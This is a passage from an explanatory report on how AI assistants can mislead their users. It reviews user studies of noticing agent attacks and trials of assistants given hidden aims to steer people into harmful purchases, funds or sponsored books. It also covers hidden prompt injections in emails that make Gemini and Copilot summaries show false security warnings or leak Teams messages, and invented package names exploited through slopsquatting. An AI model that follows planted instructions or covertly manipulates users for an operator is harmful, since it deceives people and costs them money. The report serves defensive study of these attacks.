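Trust in the agent's output during the task was a much better predictor of whether people noticed attacks. People with low trust noticed 23% of attacks, while those with higher trust noticed 7%. But participants rated their trust after the task, when anyone who had spotted a false price or an odd spelling would naturally give a low rating. Noticing the attack may have caused the distrust, so these figures don't show that sceptical people are safer.

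### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues claim that experts notice fewer attacks than other people. With the one-time notice, people with advanced IT or coding skills perceived 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Experts also perceived a slightly smaller share with the reminder and the alert. Li and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work and assume that the agent produced it honestly.

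These percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for experts and 33 of 342 for non-experts. Li and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. A standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a gap of this size would often appear by chance if experts and non-experts were equally good.

The two groups didn't do the same mix of tasks either. The study steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the medical report and the two coding tasks, and if those attacks were harder to spot, experts would seem worse at noticing attacks than they are. Comparing people on the same task avoids this problem but leaves very small groups. In the task about finding a software package, none of the experts noticed the attack and 8.1% of the others did, which fits 0 of 22 people against 3 of 37. The coding tasks were also meant for people with technical jobs or several years of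 coding experience, so the 37 "general users" were hardly beginners.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed an automatic check, and some passed the check but contained a hidden error. Beginners caught and fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

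The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and nobody had planted the errors to exploit the user. Expertise may help people find faulty code but not a malicious package with a convincing name. The two studies don't support a general rule that experts are easier to deceive.

The evidence on education is just as mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a statistically significant difference. Fan and colleagues found that less educated people were more vulnerable, but their study measured trust rather than whether people noticed attacks. An organisation shouldn't excuse its experts from checks, but it has no good reason to treat them as its most vulnerable people.

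### Warnings that make people feel safer

Some participants who missed the attack trusted AI more afterwards, and Li and colleagues report that this was more common among those who had seen the reminder or the alert. An IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Users who think this way may take the absence of an alert as a sign that they are safe. This helps attackers, because any manipulation that the detector misses will seem to have passed a check.

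The experiment can't show how much of the extra trust came from the warnings. Participants who noticed nothing wrong had just watched an agent complete three tasks, apparently well, and might have trusted it more even without the warnings. A group with honest agents would have helped here too.

Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that people welcome interruptions, because participants with the alert rated the experience as the most pleasant. But the high score, 4.59 out of 5, came from people in that group who had not noticed an attack, while those who had noticed one gave 3.96. This difference fits a false sense of security at least as well as gratitude for the warning.

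The paper also treats willingness to recommend the system as a sign of earned trust. But the survey question was whether people would recommend *the experiment* to others to raise awareness of AI safety, so someone could answer yes because the agents had alarmed them.

### Friction that makes checking easy

Li and colleagues' main design advice is "calibrated friction", which means interrupting people enough to break their concentration on the task, while making the answer easy to check. They base it on how widely the alert's effect varied between tasks. With the alert, the perception rate rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for transport and from 9.3% to 15% for email.

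A reader can spot "Universität" in a letter at a glance and check an invented citation by clicking on it. Checking a fare or the origin of an email takes longer. The explanation makes sense, but only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 40% means eight people and 15% means three. Li and colleagues also inferred how hard each task was to check rather than varying it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the idea more directly. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks for permission to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the request looks fine unless the user knows where the file came from. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four approval screens and made twelve decisions,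 half of them about legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

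The test included legitimate requests, so it can show whether people judged requests better or just became more suspicious of all of them. From the first screen to the last, approval of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points and approval of legitimate ones by only six, so people mostly got better at telling the two apart. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Joining the steps into one statement may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranges from a drop of about 20 points in approval of harmful requests to a rise of four.

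A separate recorder supplied the facts on these screens and never relied on the agent's own account. This independence matters when an agent gives advice. For example, an alert about the takeover story could open both companies' announcement pages beside the order form, so the user could check the story in seconds. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* likewise concludes that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

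Adding friction to a warning doesn't necessarily make it more protective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues made one group type a reply to the barking dog before continuing, and had predicted that this would work best. That group followed the assistant's steering 63.0% of the time, which was not reliably better than having no warning.

People may also pause at a permission prompt and still approve an action they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group set a rule in advance for each kind of action, "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133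 when the agent asked.

Having fewer prompts didn't make these people more careful with the ones they got. They saw about 11 on average, and another group, which had to approve all 18 actions, blocked more of the unrequested ones. Over a longer period, frequent prompts may still wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompts showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files.

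### Training with simulated attacks

Li and colleagues also propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people can fall for an attack without real consequences. Among participants who had seen the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. They told the experimenters this minutes after the questionnaire had informed them about the attacks. They were also the participants who needed training least, since they had already noticed an attack.

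The experiment could provide a better test. If the questionnaire revealed each attack right after the task, as the published example does, everyone had two short lessons before their third task. If the order of the tasks also varied, comparing how often people perceived the attack in their first and third tasks would show whether the lessons worked.

Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that people don't learn which AI to distrust unless they are shown its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was usually right or usually wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the good assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they had learned nothing useful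 about which assistant to trust. A user whose agent has overcharged them for rides is in the same position, because they never see the real fare.

Feedback may also improve people's checking. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed before they wrote three more. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although some of the improvement could be due to practice. Describing the tricks in advance did less. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed two groups on manipulation before they met the assistant. Those groups followed its steering about 60% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

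But caution may fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who had just seen the agent's code fail a check caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the next task. When they saw one correct program in between, they caught 1 of 11. These samples are tiny, but an investor whose assistant gives good advice every day could go years between a training session and the first real attack.

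## A trial of assistants with hidden aims

In most of the attacks described so far, an outsider manipulates an agent that its provider set up honestly. A provider can also write manipulation into the agent's instructions. In February 2025, researchers published a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed purchases or emotional problems with an AI assistant. For about two-thirds of them, the assistant had a hidden aim of talking them into a harmful choice.

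### Three assistants and four options

All three versions of the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral version was instructed to give unbiased help. The manipulative version earned 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third version had the same aim and points system, plus a list of eleven psychological tactics such as flattery, guilt, false urgency and invented evidence.

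The financial group had 116 people, who considered a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Each task described an imaginary shopper's needs and budget and offered four products without brand names. One product suited the shopper. Another showed signs of a scam, with a low price, few reviews and sales by pre-order only. The third cost more than the budget, and the fourth looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

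The other 117 people considered low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option was to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers took the highest-rated option as the person's choice. They counted a negative shift when someone moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. For example, they would count a negative shift if someone first gave the suitable tracker 8 and the scam 5, then gave them 6 and 7.

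The table gives the percentage of decisions in each group.

| Task and assistant | Negative shift | Positive shift | Kept the best option | Kept a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3 | 31.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| Financial, manipulative | 61.4 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 23.7 |
| Financial, manipulative with tactics | 59.6 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8 | 28.2 | 37.6 | 21.4 |
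| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3 | 11.7 | 25.2 | 20.7 |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 41.5 | 13.0 | 26.8 | 18.7 |

The hidden aim raised negative shifts by 33 percentage points in the financial tasks (95% interval roughly 21 to 45) and by about 30 points in the emotional tasks (roughly 18 to 41). This simple calculation treats each person's three decisions as independent, so the true intervals are probably a little wider, but the effect is still far too large to be chance.

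Negative shifts were more common in the financial tasks, even with the neutral assistant. The hidden aim increased them by about the same amount in both domains, so the trial gives little reason to think people are easier to manipulate about money than about their feelings. The financial options may simply have been harder to tell apart.

### Whether the tactics helped

The list of tactics made no clear difference. In the financial tasks, negative shifts were about two points lower with the list than without it, but the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise. With the list, the average rating of the option the assistant was promoting was higher in the financial tasks (7.55 against 7.04) and lower in the emotional ones (6.61 against 7.19), but neither difference was statistically significant.

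Psychological tactics may still be useful despite this result. The plain manipulative assistant also had instructions to consider the user's beliefs and weaknesses and then choose a strategy, and GPT-4o had presumably learned plenty of strategies from its training data. The comparison tests only whether a written list of tactics adds anything to that. The result is convenient for attackers, because a one-sentence aim takes no expertise to write.

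The assistant with the list rarely used the tactics people learn to look for in scams. In the financial tasks, 30% of its messages associated the promoted product with pleasant feelings and 23% steered attention away from its drawbacks. Only 3% used urgency and 4% contained invented information. A filter for pressure and false facts would have missed most of the manipulation.

Few participants mentioned an ulterior motive in their written comments on the financial tasks. Nobody with the neutral assistant did, compared with 5 of 38 people with the manipulative assistant and 11 of 38 with the assistant that had the list. The list may have made the manipulation easier to notice, although with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

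### When the operator is the adversary

An assistant's operator is the company or person that runs it and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally can't see this prompt. The model already treats the prompt as legitimate, so an operator who wants to mislead users doesn't have to hide text in a web page or poison the assistant's memory.

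When the operator is hostile, the false advice depends only on whether the model follows the operator's instruction. In the takeover trade, half of the 200 assistants passed on the false story, and 20 users bought the shares. If the company that ran the assistants owned the shares and told all 200 to recommend them, 40 users would buy, and nobody would need to publish a false story.

An ordinary business may have reason to give its assistant a hidden aim. A bank may want it to favour the bank's own funds, and a shop may take money to promote a brand. An employee who can edit the prompt, or a thief with that employee's password, could also add an aim without the company's knowledge.

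A threat model that trusts the operator doesn't cover these attacks. Gao and colleagues distrust only outside sources, so their defence looks for an outside passage that made the agent misbehave, and here there isn't one. Source labels and integrity codes would be accurate. The operator keeps the logs and may be able to change them. OWASP includes misaligned agents in its Top 10, but that description doesn't fit well either, because this agent does exactly what its operator wants.

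The entry to add to a threat model depends on who is drawing it up. An honest operator should list unauthorised changes to the prompt as a threat, and could require two people to approve each change. A company that buys an assistant from a supplier, like a private user, should treat the supplier's aims as unknown.

### Larger trials with something at stake

The 233 participants in the trial rated products for an imaginary shopper instead of buying any, and were paid about £8 whichever products they preferred. People spending their own money might resist more. The required ten turns may also have given the assistant more time to persuade than a hurried shopper would allow, though far less than an assistant used every day would have. Later trials used newer models and small real rewards.

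*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest trial. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, 3,309 of them on a financial task. Those participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked to a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one fund and was told not to deceive or invent facts. Others talked to a model that was also told to use manipulative tactics. A third group read cards that favoured one fund. At the end, participants could keep a small bonus, $1 in the US, or risk some of it on the strategy they had chosen.

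These percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published for the financial task.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35.2 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| Moved much further into the promoted fund, having started neutral or in favour | 16.8 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Risked some of the bonus | 52.1 | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| Asked to consult a professional adviser | 17.0 | 19.2 | 19.7 |

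The odds of switching funds were 3.05 times as high with the covert goal alone as with the cards (95% interval 2.33 to 3.98), and 3.44 times as high with the tactics added (2.63 to 4.51). The odds of risking the bonus were 1.38 and 1.52 times as high, respectively. The differences in asking for an adviser could be due to chance.

The effect on real money was therefore much smaller than the effect on the imaginary portfolio. But the bonus is an imperfect test because people staked it on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, even one the model had argued against. The trial also had no honest assistant for comparison, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from conversation being more engaging than cards. In addition, neither fund was plainly the wrong choice.

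The two trials partly disagree about how much tactics matter. In DeepMind's financial task, the tactics reliably increased only the share of people who moved further into a fund they hadn't opposed. They mattered more in a health task about food supplements. Among people who had preferred the other supplement, 55% switched after talking to the model with tactics, compared with 41% for the model with only a covert goal and 46% for the cards, which showed a few printed reviews. The covert goal alone therefore did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it duller to talk to, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful in the health task. The 233-person trial found strong effects in both of its domains, but that result may not extend to others.

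A trial from the University of Bayreuth gives better evidence of harm because one of its two options was always worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index, and paid them more for choosing well. Each fund was cheaper on one of two fees, but for any given contribution one cost less overall. The university's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 3,700 people, about 64% chose the better fund without advice, 87% did with a chatbot that recommended it, and 34% did with a chatbot instructed to recommend the worse one.

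Financial knowledge stopped helping people once the chatbot misled them. Among those who chose to invest larger amounts, who generally knew more about finance, over 87% picked the better fund unaided, but fewer than 50% did after bad advice from the chatbot. Human advisers, whom the researchers also paid to persuade, influenced people less than the chatbot did in either direction.

These figures also help explain why people keep listening. If a share q of assistants is honest, following the typical assistant beats deciding alone when

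87q + 34(1 − q) > 64,

which holds when q is above about 57%. A market in which four assistants in ten were crooked would still leave the average user of this kind of advice slightly better off than someone who ignored it. The users of the crooked ones would lose, and they would have trouble finding out which those were. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports that participants trusted an extroverted adviser more than a conscientious one, even though its advice was worse.

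### Telling users about the assistant's aims

Greubel and colleagues tested disclosure as a remedy for hidden aims. They presented one chatbot as a bank's and told participants that the bank might profit from their choice, but this did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Among people investing smaller amounts, 85% chose the better fund after advice from the bank's chatbot, compared with 74% after good advice from a neutrally presented one. Some of them may have taken the bank's name as a sign of expertise rather than as a warning.

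*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific disclosure. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, used either a search page or one of five leading models to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias and could name the promoted books |
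|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is the average accuracy score, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels roughly doubled this score, but most people still took a sponsored book. The share who did fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 12-point drop to a one-point rise, so a large protective effect is unlikely. The two groups also took part in different months, which makes a small effect harder to judge.

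The labels may have failed because they marked the sponsored books but didn't alert readers that the model was underselling the others. Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that people most often chose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way. These are associations, since the models chose their own methods. Sometimes the models also presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

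Participants lost little in this trial, because a random sponsored book is as likely to be good as any other. They were about as willing to keep their book instead of taking $1 whether or not the model had persuaded them. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. But a customer who chose a bad fund or stock may be content only because they haven't discovered the cost yet.

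Disclosure has worked better when a separate program warned users at the moment of manipulation, as with the barking cartoon dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested. A hostile operator is unlikely to install such a program, so the warning would have to come from something the operator doesn't control, such as the user's browser.

### Checking the operator from outside

Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from commercial aims, limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use, and having independent auditors inspect system prompts. Fabian Herweg, who led the Bayreuth study, also calls for monitoring and audits. Nobody tested these measures in the trials.

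Reading the prompt would help an auditor less than it seems if they looked only for manipulative language. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a prompt can look harmless and only state a goal, and in the financial tasks a goal alone was nearly enough. The auditor should look for any aim that could conflict with the user's, and would also need proof that the operator uses the prompt it handed over.

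Testing the assistant's behaviour avoids that problem. An auditor posing as a customer could ask an assistant to choose between two funds, then swap their fees and ask again. An honest assistant would recommend the cheaper fund each time, so sticking with the same fund would suggest bias. Where no choice is plainly right, as with novels, the auditor could compare how the assistant describes different products over many conversations. In the trial by Salvi and colleagues, the persuading models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and 29 more when instructed to hide what they were doing. A single customer would hardly notice the difference, but an auditor could detect it across a few hundred test conversations, unless the operator recognised the auditor and served an honest version of the assistant.

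## Phishing and malware that reach users through an assistant's answers

Email gives an attacker an easy way to reach somebody else's assistant, because anyone can email a stranger and common office software now offers to summarise the inbox. Researchers have shown that hidden text in an email can put a false warning into the summary, and criminals have started sending emails with similar text. A coding assistant can also lead its user to malware without any attacker influencing it. It can recommend software that doesn't exist, and a criminal can then publish malware under that name.

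### False warnings in email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on the Gemini assistant in Google's Workspace office software. A researcher had reported it to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for flaws in AI products (Startup Daily, *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*). The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that also contains an instruction in invisible text. When the recipient asks Gemini for a summary, it follows the hidden instruction and ends the summary with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number to call. The attacker can then ask callers for their passwords.

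The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to flag. The warning appears in Google's own interface and looks as if Google wrote it. Figueroa rated the risk as moderate, because an attacker can send the email in bulk but gains nothing unless the recipient asks for a summary and acts on it.

Google published countermeasures after similar reports in 2024, but the attack still worked in July 2025. Google then said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and was blocking phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Tom's Guide reported that Google had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside tests.

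The security company Permiso found the same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* explains that the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's summary button refused to process an email with an obvious planted instruction, but it sometimes let parts of the attacker's text through when the researchers put the instruction in a longer, more natural email. The Copilot chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, was the most likely to add the attacker's message, such as a security alert about an unknown device with a link to click. A user who had seen Copilot refuse a suspicious email in Outlook might well trust it more in Teams.

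Permiso also got Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and include them in the attacker's link, so a user who clicked it could send the messages to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days and finished fixing it 47 days after the report. Both the Gemini and the Copilot attacks were demonstrations, and both relied on the user to phone or click.

### Hidden instructions in real emails

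In July 2025, the security company Barracuda reported that its analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails (Barracuda, *Threat Spotlight*, 2025). It published a fuller account of one campaign in October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email that appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox. The email included a password-protected attachment, which is hard for security software to inspect, and gave the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or a stolen password.

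The hidden text gave the attacker a second chance to deceive people who ignored the email. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), written for the security company Malwarebytes, explains that these people might later ask an assistant to summarise their inbox and find the same message presented as legitimate or urgent. The attacker's request would then appear to be a recommendation from their own assistant.

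Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. This closely resembles OWASP's scenario of a copilot that supplies an attacker's bank details. An employee would still have to change the details or send the money.

According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the email-security company Sublime saw a second campaign on 22 October, within weeks of the first. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and posed as messages from the founders or chief executives of the recipients' companies. They carried invoices for about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained invisible text addressed to any agent that summarised the email or could act on it.

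These intercepted emails show that criminals are trying the method, but they don't show that an assistant followed the instruction or that anybody paid. Barracuda didn't say how common the campaign it reported was, and Arntz describes the harm as a possibility.

Earlier in the year, Sublime's own researchers, Bertiger and Wescott, had called prompt injection against agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept" and expected little of it until such agents became common. Most of the hidden text they saw was meant for security filters. One phishing email contained a passage from a real Adidas newsletter and another a scene from a romance novel, both meant to make an AI filter judge the message harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that imitated technical information from a web browser.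 In all three cases, the email itself deceives the person, as in ordinary phishing, and no assistant gives them false advice.

Attackers can also exploit trust in AI answers without tampering with the victim's assistant. Chapman University (2026) warned its staff and students about an active campaign in which malicious search advertisements led Mac users to AI chat conversations prepared by an attacker. Someone looking for a way to free disk space would find what seemed to be a chatbot's helpful instructions and, by following them, install a program that steals information.

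### How often a summary repeats planted text

How often hidden instructions succeed depends heavily on how the developer builds the summariser. Gibney, working for the security company Forcepoint, tested an unprotected email summariser in August 2026 (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). The summariser sent the whole email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, with a one-line request for a summary. The reader saw 537 characters of text, while the model received 1,009.

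In all ten runs with the hidden text, the summary gave the attacker's date and the attacker's amount, €46,200, which was more than five times the real one. None of these summaries included the real deadline or mentioned that the email contained two versions. The ten summaries of the clean email had none of these errors. Gibney wrote down the criteria in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy, but also set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so ten successes with one email are closer to one result repeated than to ten separate tests.

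Better-protected agents can resist far more of these attacks. In the DTap finance tests, material planted in web pages and emails succeeded against GPT models only 1% to 4% of the time, although attacks on some web agents usually worked. The success rate for email summaries could be higher, because getting an agent to add a sentence to a summary may be easier than getting it to make a trade the user didn't request.

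Even a low rate may be worthwhile for an attacker, because email costs little to send. Suppose someone sends a false warning to 100,000 people, a tenth of them ask for a summary, and a quarter of those who see the warning phone the number.

Calls with a 2% success rate = 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 50

Calls with an unprotected summariser = 100,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 2,500

Protecting the model prevents 98% of the calls in this example, far more than any warning achieved in the experiments with people, but the attacker can still speak to 50 potential victims.

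These rates also leave out false information that contains no instruction. In September 2026, Forcepoint's researchers forged an earlier exchange inside an email and gave the email to a summariser. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that the forgery could change the summary even when it was visible and had no wording that resembled a command. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, says false amounts and dates could reach the reader this way. A model could ignore every planted instruction and still repeat a forged message, as the portfolio assistant repeated the takeover story.

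### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers routinely download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Language models that write code also recommend packages, and sometimes they invent a plausible name for one that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns that models often invent a certain name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

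This attack only requires predicting a mistake the assistant will make, without compromising it. The assistant reads no planted text and its memory is intact, so defences against prompt injection do not stop the attack. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the coding agent recommended a malicious package because someone had put a false guide in its knowledge base.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

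An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if the model gives it to other people as well. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back in all ten answers in 43% of cases, and never came back in 39%. An attacker could therefore find many of the recurring names by asking common questions. The models tested are now several generations old, and an assistant that searches the registry before answering should invent fewer names, so these percentages are not estimates for today's assistants.

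An earlier test suggested that people do install such packages. Lanyado (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published an empty package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public research projects included it. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who followed an assistant's advice is unknown. The package was harmless, but if it had been malicious, developers would have taken the harmful step themselves by installing it.

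### What each defence can stop

Removing hidden text is the most direct defence against the attacks on Gemini and Copilot. The safest way is to give the model only what the reader would see. Gibney recommends extracting the displayed text, and Microsoft (2026) says its email filter can take a picture of a message and read the words from it. Another approach is to search for known hiding methods, which Apollo Raines, a developer whom Arntz interviewed, calls "an arms race". This is less reliable because attackers keep finding new methods.

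Labelling text with its source can help both the model and the reader. Developers can mark an email as untrusted when they pass it to the model, which may make the model less likely to follow instructions in it. For the reader, Figueroa suggests separating the assistant's own words from text taken from the email. A password warning is much less convincing under the heading "The sender wrote". The program around the model should add that heading, since a manipulated model might omit it.

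Suppressing links, which OWASP also recommends, prevents the simplest kind of phishing. Figueroa would extend the filter to phone numbers and urgent security language, which the Gemini example contained. Even the extended filter would not catch a false invoice amount. In Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, an assistant that had read planted instructions created a fake shopping page that asked for a password and card details, and offered it to the user as a file. A filter that looked only for suspicious web addresses could miss that page.

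Gibney also recommends comparing the summary with the original. A simple program could check that every amount and date in the summary appears in the visible email. It would have flagged the €46,200, which was only in the hidden text, but it would miss a false amount from a forged exchange that the reader could see.

Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because the attacker has published one under that name. A developer can also check when the package was first published, who maintains it, and whether the project it supposedly belongs to links to it. A company can go further by allowing only packages on a reviewed list, or by blocking packages published in the past few weeks. Blocking new packages gives others time to discover malware, but an attacker can publish early and wait.

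The table shows the likely effect of each defence.

| Defence | False warning in hidden text | False amount in hidden text | Forged exchange in plain view | Invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | Stops it | Stops it | None | None |
| Marking sources | Makes it less convincing | Shows that the sender supplied the figure | Helps if the label covers the whole exchange | None |
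| Suppressing links and phone numbers | Removes the means of contact | None | None | None |
| Comparing the summary with the visible email | Flags the phone number | Flags the amount | None | None |
| Allowing only reviewed packages | None | None | None | Stops it unless the reviewer is also fooled |

Neither Figueroa nor Gibney measured how much these defences reduce successful attacks. The case for removing hidden text is still strong, since a model can't follow text it never receives. The effect of source labels on readers is less certain, because the "Sponsored" labels in the book trial changed few people's choices.

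### Why incidents are hard to count

Counts of hidden text can greatly exaggerate the number of attacks on assistants. Microsoft built a search for a type of invisible character made well known by prompt injection research. The first version also caught innocent emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After engineers fixed this, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

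The messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an assistant. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise the words. One phishing operation accounted for about 96% of the matches. Counting every match as an attack on an assistant would have given a total of millions for a week in which the search found almost none.

Incident databases can have a similar problem. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, covers emails with hidden harmless text meant to get past filters. This can reasonably be recorded as an incident involving AI, but it shouldn't count towards a total of people misled by their assistants. Google's researchers found 32% more malicious hidden instructions on the web in February 2026 than in November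 2025, according to Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*. That figure doesn't measure how many agents or people fell for them.

Losses from these attacks are likely to go uncounted because the assistant's part in them is hard to see. Suppose a financial controller reads an assistant's email summary that includes a false priority task and pays an $88,000 invoice. As in the takeover trade, the records show only an authorised person's approval. An investigator who opens the email sees a normal-looking invoice and files the case as ordinary invoice fraud. To discover the assistant's part, the investigator would have to inspect the email's underlying code and know what the summary said. If the company didn't keep the summary, a new one may not include the false task, because the provider may have since fixed the flaw.

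Installing a malicious package also leaves an ordinary-looking record, because the developer had permission to install software. The package's strange name could look like a typing error. An investigator may never learn where the name came from unless someone kept the conversation with the coding assistant.

Google's lack of evidence for real attacks on Gemini summaries is only mildly reassuring, because a user who phones the number in a false warning does so outside Google's systems and may report the theft to a bank or the police without mentioning the summary. Companies could make such cases easier to find by keeping the exact text the assistant received and its answer, and by asking fraud victims whether they had read a summary first. Some cases would still be unclear, because Barracuda's emails tried to persuade both the recipient and the assistant, and a person who read the email and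 the summary might not know which had convinced them.

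## Confirming and delaying payments outside the agent

Fraudsters persuaded people to send them money long before AI agents existed, so banks and brokers already have controls for harmful payments that customers authorise themselves. Some of these controls use out-of-band confirmation, which means checking an action through a channel the agent cannot write to or alter, such as the bank's own app or a call to a supplier on the phone number in an old contract.

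A control can check whether the right person gave the order, whether the bank received the order that person approved, and whether the person's reason for it was true. Payment security mostly covers the first two. The false takeover story and the false invoices exploit the third by giving the person an untrue reason to pay.

### A code that fits only one payment

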